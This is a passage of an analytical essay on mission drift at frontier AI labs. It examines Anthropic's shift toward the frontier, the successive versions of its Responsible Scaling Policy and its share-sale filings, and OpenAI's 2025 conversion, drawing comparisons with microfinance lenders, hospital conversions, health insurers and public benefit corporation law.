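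Forecasts could help show whether one lab's distrust of another is justified or merely convenient. Anthropic could ask its staff to estimate anonymously how likely OpenAI is to keep each of its public safety promises. If they gave ten promises a 30% chance each and OpenAI kept about three, their distrust would look accurate. If OpenAI kept eight, and staff underestimated it again on later promises, their distrust would look like bias. OpenAI's staff could do the same for Anthropic.

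Another test is whether a lab will say beforehand what a rival would have to do to earn its trust, and then act differently when the rival does it. A lab with well-founded doubts should be able to name a condition, such as giving METR the same access that Anthropic has given it, while a lab that needs a reason to distrust its rivals will keep adding new ones. It would also be evidence of good faith if Anthropic supported a limit that restricted it more than OpenAI, or if OpenAI kept backing a limit based on loss after falling behind on that measure.

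## How missions drift

*Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) links mission drift to the market and political pressures on social enterprises, which pursue a social purpose by selling something. An AI lab that sells access to its models to pay for safety work has the same basic design on a far larger scale.

### How drift happens

In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) trace mission drift to accountability. A social enterprise has both social and financial goals and answers to several groups. They distinguish "integrated" enterprises, whose customers are also the people they want to help, from "differentiated" ones, where one group pays and another benefits, such as a charity that runs a shop to fund a homeless shelter. The charity's managers will notice an unhappy shopper sooner than an unhappy resident, because only the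 shopper brings in money.

A frontier lab's customers and the people its safety work protects are mostly different groups. Companies pay for its coding agents, while the people protected by its safeguards against biological weapons pay nothing and mostly don't know about the protection.

The pressure is greater because managers can measure revenue every day but can't count the catastrophes their lab has prevented. If bonuses and budgets depend on measurable results, they will reward sales.

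New staff can also change an organisation without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80% of a lab's first 300 employees joined mainly because of safety, but only 20% of the next 4,700 did. The number who joined for that reason would grow from 240 to 1,180, but their share of the staff would fall from 80% to 24%. New investors change the balance among owners in the same way.

In the last step, a lab slowly redefines its goal. It might begin by wanting to make AI less dangerous, then decide that it needs influence to do so, and then that it needs the best models and the most customers to have influence. Each conclusion is reasonable, but by the end almost any sale counts as progress on the mission. Amodei's "race to the top" argument has this structure. He may be right that influence depends on commercial success, but the argument makes drift hard to notice from inside the lab.

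Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, divides remedies for drift into two types. An organisation can put its commercial and social work in separate parts, or combine them and choose and train staff who care about both. Separation suits a charity that runs a shop better than it suits an AI lab, because the lab's product is the source of the danger.

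### The evidence from microfinance

Microfinance means small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks neglect. Charities pioneered it, and many later became companies to raise more money and reach more borrowers.

The most famous case is Compartamos, which began in 1990 as a Mexican charity, set up a finance company in 2000 and became a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its owners, who had originally invested about $6 million, sold 30% of the shares to the public for about $450 million. Richard Rosenberg of CGAP, a microfinance research centre based at the World Bank, calculated in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007) that borrowers were paying about 86% a year in interest, before tax.

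Compartamos charged those rates before the share sale, so the sale can't have caused them. It used the profits from them to grow tenfold, from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006. Public-purpose organisations, including the original charity, owned about two-thirds of the company. Rosenberg's harder question was whether Compartamos still needed such high rates once it could borrow from commercial lenders.

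A later experiment suggests that Compartamos could have charged less. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2019) reports that the lender set different interest rates at random across 80 regions for 29 months. Where rates were lower, people borrowed enough more that profits did not change. Competitors did not cut their rates in response, which suggests that good practice may not spread by example.

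Compartamos may be unusual. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) followed nearly 400 microfinance lenders in more than 70 countries over 11 years. The average loan did not grow, and lenders did not shift towards cities or away from group lending. Loans were larger where profits were higher, but also where costs were higher, so a lender that became more efficient could keep serving small borrowers.

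Researchers use loan size to measure mission drift because small loans cost more to make per dollar lent. If processing a loan costs $30, that is 20% of a $150 loan but only 5% of a $600 one. A lender that cares mainly about profit should therefore move towards larger loans and richer clients.

But loan size is a disputed measure of drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011) that lenders often start people with small loans and offer more once they repay. If 100 clients borrow $200 each, and half of them later borrow $400, the average loan rises by 50% even though the clients are the same. A lender may also use the profit from larger loans to subsidise smaller ones. Loan size can also miss real drift, because it doesn't include the price borrowers pay. Compartamos lent a few hundred dollars at a time, so by loan size alone it looked faithful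 to its mission.

An industry average can also hide what happens to the lenders that change owners. D'Espallier and colleagues (2017), in *From NGOs to Banks*, studied charities that became shareholder-owned companies. Their running costs and the interest they charged fell, but their average loans grew. In 2008, Women's World Banking, a network of lenders to women, published a less favourable study by Christina Frank, *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift*. In the lenders she examined, women's share of borrowers fell from 88% to 60% after the change.

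So a conversion that looks like progress when judged by interest rates can look like drift when judged by who gets the loans. An AI lab risks a similar mistake if it judges how faithful it is to its mission by something easy to count, such as the length of its safety reports.

### From near the frontier to the front

Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, divides the company's history into three stages. In the first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. In the second, it decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. In the third, it came to think it desirable to push AI towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

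Public evidence supports this account in outline. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 gave him the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees later said that this had never been an explicit commitment.

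In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals on most common tests. By October 2026 Amodei was defending leadership as a principle, writing that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising them is at the frontier (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

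A lab can change its strategy for good reasons. Keeping up with the frontier became far more expensive, and a company that sold only second-best models might not have been able to afford the research. But Anthropic never announced when or why it gave up its earlier restraint.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are easier to trace because the company publishes each version. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version from September 2023, in which Anthropic said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

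The table uses the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the list of updates on Anthropic's website (2026), and a comparison by the researchers Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader permission to lower safeguards if a rival lacks them; up to six months between full tests instead of three | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
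| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing significant |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone if safeguards are not ready | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing significant | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |

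Anthropic has both added commitments to the policy and removed them. Since 2025, most of the additions have covered what the company must disclose and who can review it, while the removals have covered what it must do before going ahead. After the first version, Anthropic also dropped its promise to prepare its finances for a pause, and the changelog does not mention this.

Version 3.0 made the largest change by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moving many of the harder requirements to the second list. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The new version did not remove any safeguard already in use.

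Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. A report by RAND, a research institute, describes the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".
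- If a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

An executive put the last reason more bluntly to Time magazine, saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first, but came to think that a weak but honest promise was better than a strong one the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

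Many people had taken the old promise literally. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically. That is fair, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite whenever it becomes hard to keep.

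Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, this condition may never hold. A second promise is more useful. If every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. This is close to the conditional commitment that Mengesha recommended.

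### Choices that cost Anthropic money

Amodei's list of nine costly decisions was a response to Calvin of Encode AI, who had criticized version 3.0, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended version 3.0 as necessary flexibility.

Some of Amodei's examples are hard to explain as a pursuit of revenue. He estimates in Constantin that holding back Mythos probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also lost a powerful customer's goodwill by refusing to drop limits on military use. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt the company but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to make them.

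Amodei also points to a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the founders have separately pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. These are large financial sacrifices, but they are not the same as restraint in building AI. They could even add to the pressure to grow, because the charities will receive more if the shares do well.

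Zarkesh writes that Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep a business customer's data, and then reversed the decision. The reversal seems to have been a response to customers, and Zarkesh counts it as a case of a company dropping a safety policy because of competition.

### What the share-sale filings disclosed

Anthropic's filings show how much the company now depends on growth. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

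Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers. Its total commitments to buy computing power and lease chips were as much as $750 billion in October, and it owes much of that regardless of how much computing power its customers use. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

A week later the figure was higher, at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's rate of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, and that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

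Mowshowitz found that the company had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion. But that is only about 15% of what it has promised to spend, so it needs years of growth or much more money from investors.

These commitments would make a long pause expensive, though not impossible. Anthropic promised in 2023 to arrange its finances so that it could pause, but by 2026 they depended on growth. It could still stop training larger models and keep selling the ones it has. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so in principle it could shift some computing from research to customers. But customers might leave for a rival's newer model, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips.

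### Labs without customers

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid this dependence by putting off all sales until it has built a safe superintelligence. But it still needs staff, and it needs investors, who gave it about $3 billion in its first year. In June 2025 its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might reconsider his company's plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He said that superintelligence could take longer than expected and that the public might need to see powerful AI to understand it. Anthropic's founders have made similar arguments for releasing models, but Sutskever's company had no product revenue to protect. His case shows that a lab can move towards selling AI without pressure from existing customers, although its investors would presumably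 welcome the change.

Sutskever also argued that rivals outspent Safe Superintelligence by less than it seemed, because they used so much of their computing power to serve customers. Anthropic's later figures are evidence against this, since six months of its research computing cost more than three times the total Safe Superintelligence had raised by then.

Yoshua Bengio's LawZero goes further and does without investors as well. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic. It is working on what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could check whether another AI's planned action was dangerous.

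LawZero still depends on its donors, but they want safety research and don't expect a return. Relying on donations also keeps it small. In early 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of LawZero's launch funding on research computing about every 13 hours. LawZero therefore can't build the most capable models to study them, and it has to persuade frontier labs or governments to use what it invents.

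### Telling drift from a change of mind

People inside a drifting organisation usually believe their reasons, so asking whether they are sincere doesn't help much. Outsiders can learn more by asking four questions about a change:

1. What did the organisation learn between making the commitment and dropping it?
2. Did it drop the commitment just as keeping it was about to become expensive?
3. Did it clearly tell the people who had relied on the commitment?
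4. Has it said what would make it change back, in terms that others can check?

An honest change of view should do well on most of these tests, though none is decisive alone. Suspicious timing, for example, can have an innocent cause, because a company may discover that a rule is badly designed only when it first has to apply it.

Only some of Anthropic's reasons for removing its promise to pause were new. It had learned that its tests were ambiguous and that governments were slow to act, but it already knew about competition. Its first policy included an exception for a reckless rival in an extreme emergency. In version 3.0, Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

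The timing of version 3.0 of the policy looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's first threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

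Anthropic does better on openness. It announced the change, published its reasons and admitted which of its hopes had failed. It also named conditions under which it would delay again, though one of them, having a clear lead, is so demanding that it may never be met. In November it postponed a training run when no rule required it to, which suggests it had not given up on restraint altogether. The change looks partly like an honest correction to a promise the company should not have made so confidently, and partly like drift.

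Anthropic's move from staying near the frontier to leading it is harder to defend. Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that a company at the frontier has more influence, but he has not published evidence that would let others check how much more. The change was gradual and each better model brought in more revenue, so no single moment looks suspicious. Anthropic did not announce the change to the investors and employees who thought they had been told something different, and it has not said what would persuade it to fall back to second place.

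Critics have focused more on the dropped promise to pause, perhaps because Anthropic put it in writing and then removed it. The unannounced change of strategy is the clearer case of drift on these four questions.

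## What happened when nonprofits became businesses

Mission drift is hard to measure, partly because it rarely has a starting date. A nonprofit's conversion to a business does, so economists can compare the organization before and after. More than 400 American hospitals and several large health insurers have converted since the 1980s. OpenAI's conversion in October 2025 is only one case, and an unusual one because a nonprofit still controls the company.

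### Who gets the money

Nobody owns a nonprofit the way shareholders own a company. The organisation owns its buildings, patents and savings, but it must use them for the purpose in its charter and can't pay out profits to the people who run it. If it sells its business to investors, it should receive a fair price, and the money must still serve a charitable purpose, usually through a foundation. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer in the 1990s, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion.

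The main danger is that the nonprofit is sold for too little. Suppose a nonprofit hospital is worth $100 million, and the managers who negotiate its sale expect good jobs with the buyer. If they accept $60 million, the buyer gains $40 million at the charity's expense. A company's shareholders would object to such a deal because they would lose money, but the hospital's future patients probably don't know about it.

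State attorneys general therefore act for the people a charity is meant to help. For OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also had a role, because state law makes that office responsible for charitable assets held in California, even by out-of-state nonprofits.

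A nonprofit that gives up the right to choose a company's directors should be paid for that control as well as for its share of expected profits, because control is valuable in itself. In October 2024, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025).

But even a generous price does not protect the people who use the service. Patients can get worse care from a hospital's new owner when the charity that sold it was paid its full value.

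### Deaths after hospitals converted

*Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) studied 73,503 hospital stays by older Americans between 1984 and 1995. In its sample, 133 hospitals changed from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership, and 81 changed the other way. The study adjusted for patients' age, illness and disability, and used hospitals that didn't convert to account for national trends.

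They also measured death rates in the years before each conversion. Otherwise, they might have blamed the new owners for a rise that had already begun.

The table shows the share of patients who died within a year of admission to a hospital that became for-profit. The adjusted figures are percentage-point changes from the period five or more years before the conversion. One column compares each hospital with its own past, and the other compares hospitals within the same area.

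| Time of admission | Died within a year | Adjusted change, same hospital | Adjusted change, same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more years before | 24.8% | – | – |
| 3–4 years before | 29.4% | −0.1 | +3.2 |
| 1–2 years before | 26.6% | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Year of conversion | 24.8% | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| 1–2 years after | 38.7% | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| 3 or more years after | 33.2% | +0.1 | +5.2 |

Deaths rose sharply in the first two years after nonprofit hospitals became for-profit. They then returned to their earlier level by one estimate and stayed somewhat higher by the other. Hospitals that stopped being for-profit had no such rise, so disruption from changing owners probably doesn't fully explain it.

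Picone and colleagues suspect that staff cuts contributed to the deaths. Wages and salaries fell steeply in the year of conversion, and staffing was lowest one to two years later, when deaths were highest. Operating margins eventually rose by about 6 percentage points. Patients can judge a hospital's rooms and food, but they can't easily tell whether it ran enough tests or planned their care after discharge. The new managers may have cut too much of this less visible care, then restored some of it when they saw the results.

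The estimate is imprecise, however. Only about 200 of the stays fell in the crucial period one to two years after conversion. The 95% confidence interval for the 9-point rise runs from about 2 to 17 points.

A much larger study found no change in death rates relative to matched hospitals that remained nonprofit. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) examined 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, with 1.8 million patients. They matched these with 631 nonprofit hospitals and compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after. The proportion of poor or minority patients did not change relative to the matched hospitals either. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the others (Healio, 2014). Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that focusing on ownership "is a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

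The two studies covered the same period after conversion, so timing can't explain the disagreement, but chance might, because Picone and colleagues had few patients in that period. The results also depend on the type of harm measured. Picone and colleagues estimated that deaths within 30 days rose by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, used other data and found no change in deaths in hospital, but more complications from pneumonia.

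Hospitals had also changed between the two periods. From 2007 Medicare published death rates for heart patients at individual hospitals, which made it riskier for a new owner to let care decline. *Changes in hospital efficiency after privatization* found that privatised German hospitals became more efficient with no sign of more in-hospital deaths. It suggests this may be because the law had begun to require public reports on quality.

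Neither American study can fully show what would have happened without the conversions. Many of the hospitals that converted were in financial trouble and might have cut staff or closed anyway. Joynt and colleagues matched hospitals by size, location and teaching status, according to the Times Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016), so some of the comparison hospitals may have been in better financial health.

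Newer studies compare for-profit and nonprofit hospitals but don't track hospitals that converted. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals considered their staffing unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died in hospital at for-profits (6.26% against 6.53%), but more had unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Both findings are consistent with for-profit hospitals economising on less visible care, but the hospitals may differ in other ways.

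### When a large insurer converts

The hospital studies measure what happened to patients of the hospitals that converted. Leemore Dafny's *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019) also measures how competitors responded. It covers Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers that became for-profit in 11 American states, across 28 local markets. Where the converting insurer had a large share of the market, both it and its rivals raised premiums.

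When a nonprofit insurer converts and raises its price, rivals might raise theirs too. In an invented example, a nonprofit with half the market charges $500 a month, so a rival that charges $560 loses many of its customers. If the nonprofit converts and raises its price to $550, the rival can charge $560 and lose few customers. The rival's owners and costs haven't changed, but it no longer has a large, cheap competitor.

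The public probably bore some of the cost. Enrolment in Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, rose in the same markets, which is consistent with some people giving up private insurance when it became more expensive.

So a mission-driven firm can restrain its rivals while it is large, and that restraint can disappear when its mission weakens. If the same were true of AI, a safety-focused lab whose mission weakened would do harm beyond its own models. But insurance customers see the premium and want it to be low, whereas most AI customers have little reason to choose a lab for its safeguards against misuse. A lab that weakened those safeguards would therefore relieve little competitive pressure on its rivals. The example it set for staff and legislators would probably matter more.

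### From a charity to a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, including $38 million from Musk. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

The caps could in principle have made OpenAI less eager to race, much like the profit-sharing promise that Bova and colleagues proposed. But they were set at 100 times the original investment, so they would have restrained only investors who expected extraordinary success.

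The nonprofit's control proved weak when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control and become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, some of which the nonprofit would receive. Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could sharply reduce its planned investment if the company did not do so by the end of 2025.

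Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of charities, unions and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still wanted to remove the caps. Its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained serious misconceptions about the company's charitable purpose.

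### The October 2025 deal

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the revised conversion. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's stake as 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

| | Company of 2019 | Plan of 2024 | Company since October 2025 |
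|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit's board | No longer the nonprofit | Foundation appoints and removes all directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, in an amount not yet settled | 26%, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped claims of investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but its 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the old rules would have given it $4 trillion, and its stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth about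 $1.35 trillion.

The change therefore leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but worse off if it becomes far richer than any company today. The right to extra shares would make up only part of that loss unless it is very generous. The profit caps were meant for this second case, in which AGI makes one company immensely wealthy. Removing them also increases the prize for winning, which makes labs hurry in Gan's model.

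Critics also dispute the price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write that no independent appraiser confirmed the foundation received fair value. They belong to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. Delaware did hire an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, and OpenAI says independent advisers helped the foundation's board. But neither attorney general's public account includes a valuation, so outsiders can't check the result.

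In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling interest. On paper, the foundation later ended up with more than that and kept control. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's value had risen by then, and Musk was both suing the company and competing with it.

### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's announcement largely overlap:

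- The company has the same mission as the foundation, and can't change it without the foundation's approval.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see its directors' information. Within a year, a second foundation director must also leave the company's board.
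- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission, gives up control or moves its headquarters out of the state.

OpenAI's safety committee has had the power to stop a release since a decision by the nonprofit's board in September 2024, according to the company's agreement with California. OpenAI later promised two state governments that the committee would keep that power. Disputes over the California agreement go to a San Francisco court, which gives Attorney General Rob Bonta a way to enforce it.

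The main weakness is the foundation's lack of independence. When the deal closed, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Even with a second director leaving the company's board, a large majority would still serve on both. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

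The foundation's board may also give up its controlling shares. California would get notice and could go to court, but the agreement does not give the attorney general an automatic veto. Aguilar and Bracy add that the company's charter does not define "safety and security", although the strictest duty on directors depends on those words.

The foundation also has a financial reason not to slow the company down. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the safety committee stopped a major release and the shares fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion. The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling most of its shares, and it could still appoint the board because its control comes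 from a separate class of stock.

### Where the foundation's money has gone

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest American charity by assets. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI.

So far the foundation has given away very little of its wealth. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. Its giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

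Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. It also received its shares only in late October 2025, and it can't easily sell a large stake in a company that is not yet on the stock market. The difficulty of selling will be a weaker excuse if OpenAI goes public, which the company filed confidentially to do in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

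### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a source of private wealth. A ruling on that claim could have settled whether OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure was lawful.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without such a ruling. After deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

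Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that he would struggle there because the timing of the suit was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Musk has lost unless an appeals court overturns the dismissal, but no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity.

The case leaves enforcement mainly to the attorneys general. Aguilar and Bracy write that Bonta's office confirmed in 2026 that it was still investigating OpenAI, though they don't say what the investigation covers.

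### What OpenAI's conversion changed

When a nonprofit hospital becomes a business, new owners and managers usually take over. At OpenAI, the same people ran the company before and after the change, and the nonprofit kept the right to choose the board. The closest parallel is therefore the microfinance lender Compartamos, which charged high interest rates long before it sold shares to the public.

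Most of OpenAI's commercial change also came before its conversion. Under the 2019 structure, it took billions of dollars from Microsoft, released ChatGPT and built a business that needed far more money. It dissolved the superalignment team 17 months before the conversion. Picone and colleagues designed their study to avoid blaming a new legal form for a decline that began earlier, and the same caution applies to OpenAI. Creating the capped-profit company in 2019 probably changed OpenAI more than the 2025 conversion did. Investors wanted the conversion because the business already depended on them.

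OpenAI's conversion removed the profit caps, exchanged the nonprofit's claim on extreme profits for a fixed share, and made it easier to raise money and sell shares to the public. It also gave two states new written promises. The final deal was clearly better than the 2024 plan for anyone who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. It left the nonprofit with about as much formal control as it had under the 2019 structure, but with a weaker claim on profits if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined.

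It is too early to look for the effect on rivals that Dafny found among insurers. Four months after OpenAI converted, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and it would have faced about the same competition if OpenAI had kept its profit caps.

The effect on safety is also hard to measure. Picone and colleagues could count deaths at many hospitals, but OpenAI is one company, and nobody can count the disasters it has prevented or made more likely. In October 2026, at the start of its second year as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute whose facts are still unclear. A single event can't show whether the conversion made the company less careful.

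It would help if OpenAI published the share of its computing power that went to safety research in each year since 2019, how long it tested each major model, and which releases the safety committee delayed. California's agreement with the company requires a public report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, but the report doesn't have to include any of this information.

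## Which legal and ownership structures hold a firm to its purpose

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware will restrain the company only if someone notices when it breaks them and has the power to respond. The same goes for a charter, a trust or a founder's promise. Five questions make such arrangements easier to compare:

- Who can act if the firm drifts from its purpose?
- What do those people know?
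- Whom can they remove?
- Who can change the rules?
- What can investors, staff or suppliers threaten?

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under a 2013 Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits, the public purpose in the company's charter, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

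A public benefit corporation (PBC) gives its directors more freedom than an ordinary company does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

The law does much less to make directors protect the public. They satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Suppose a lab's directors learn that a six-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales and halve the risk of a serious accident, from 2% to 1%. They could probably delay or go ahead without breaking the law.

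Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Nolan puts Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion, so 2% would have been about $35 billion. The $2 million threshold, about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November, makes it far easier to sue.

But the law relies on shareholders to defend other people's interests, even when doing so may cost the shareholders money, and they have almost never asked a court to do it. They may not know enough to try, because the reporting rules are weak. A PBC must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own measures, and Delaware does not require it to publish the report or have anyone check it.

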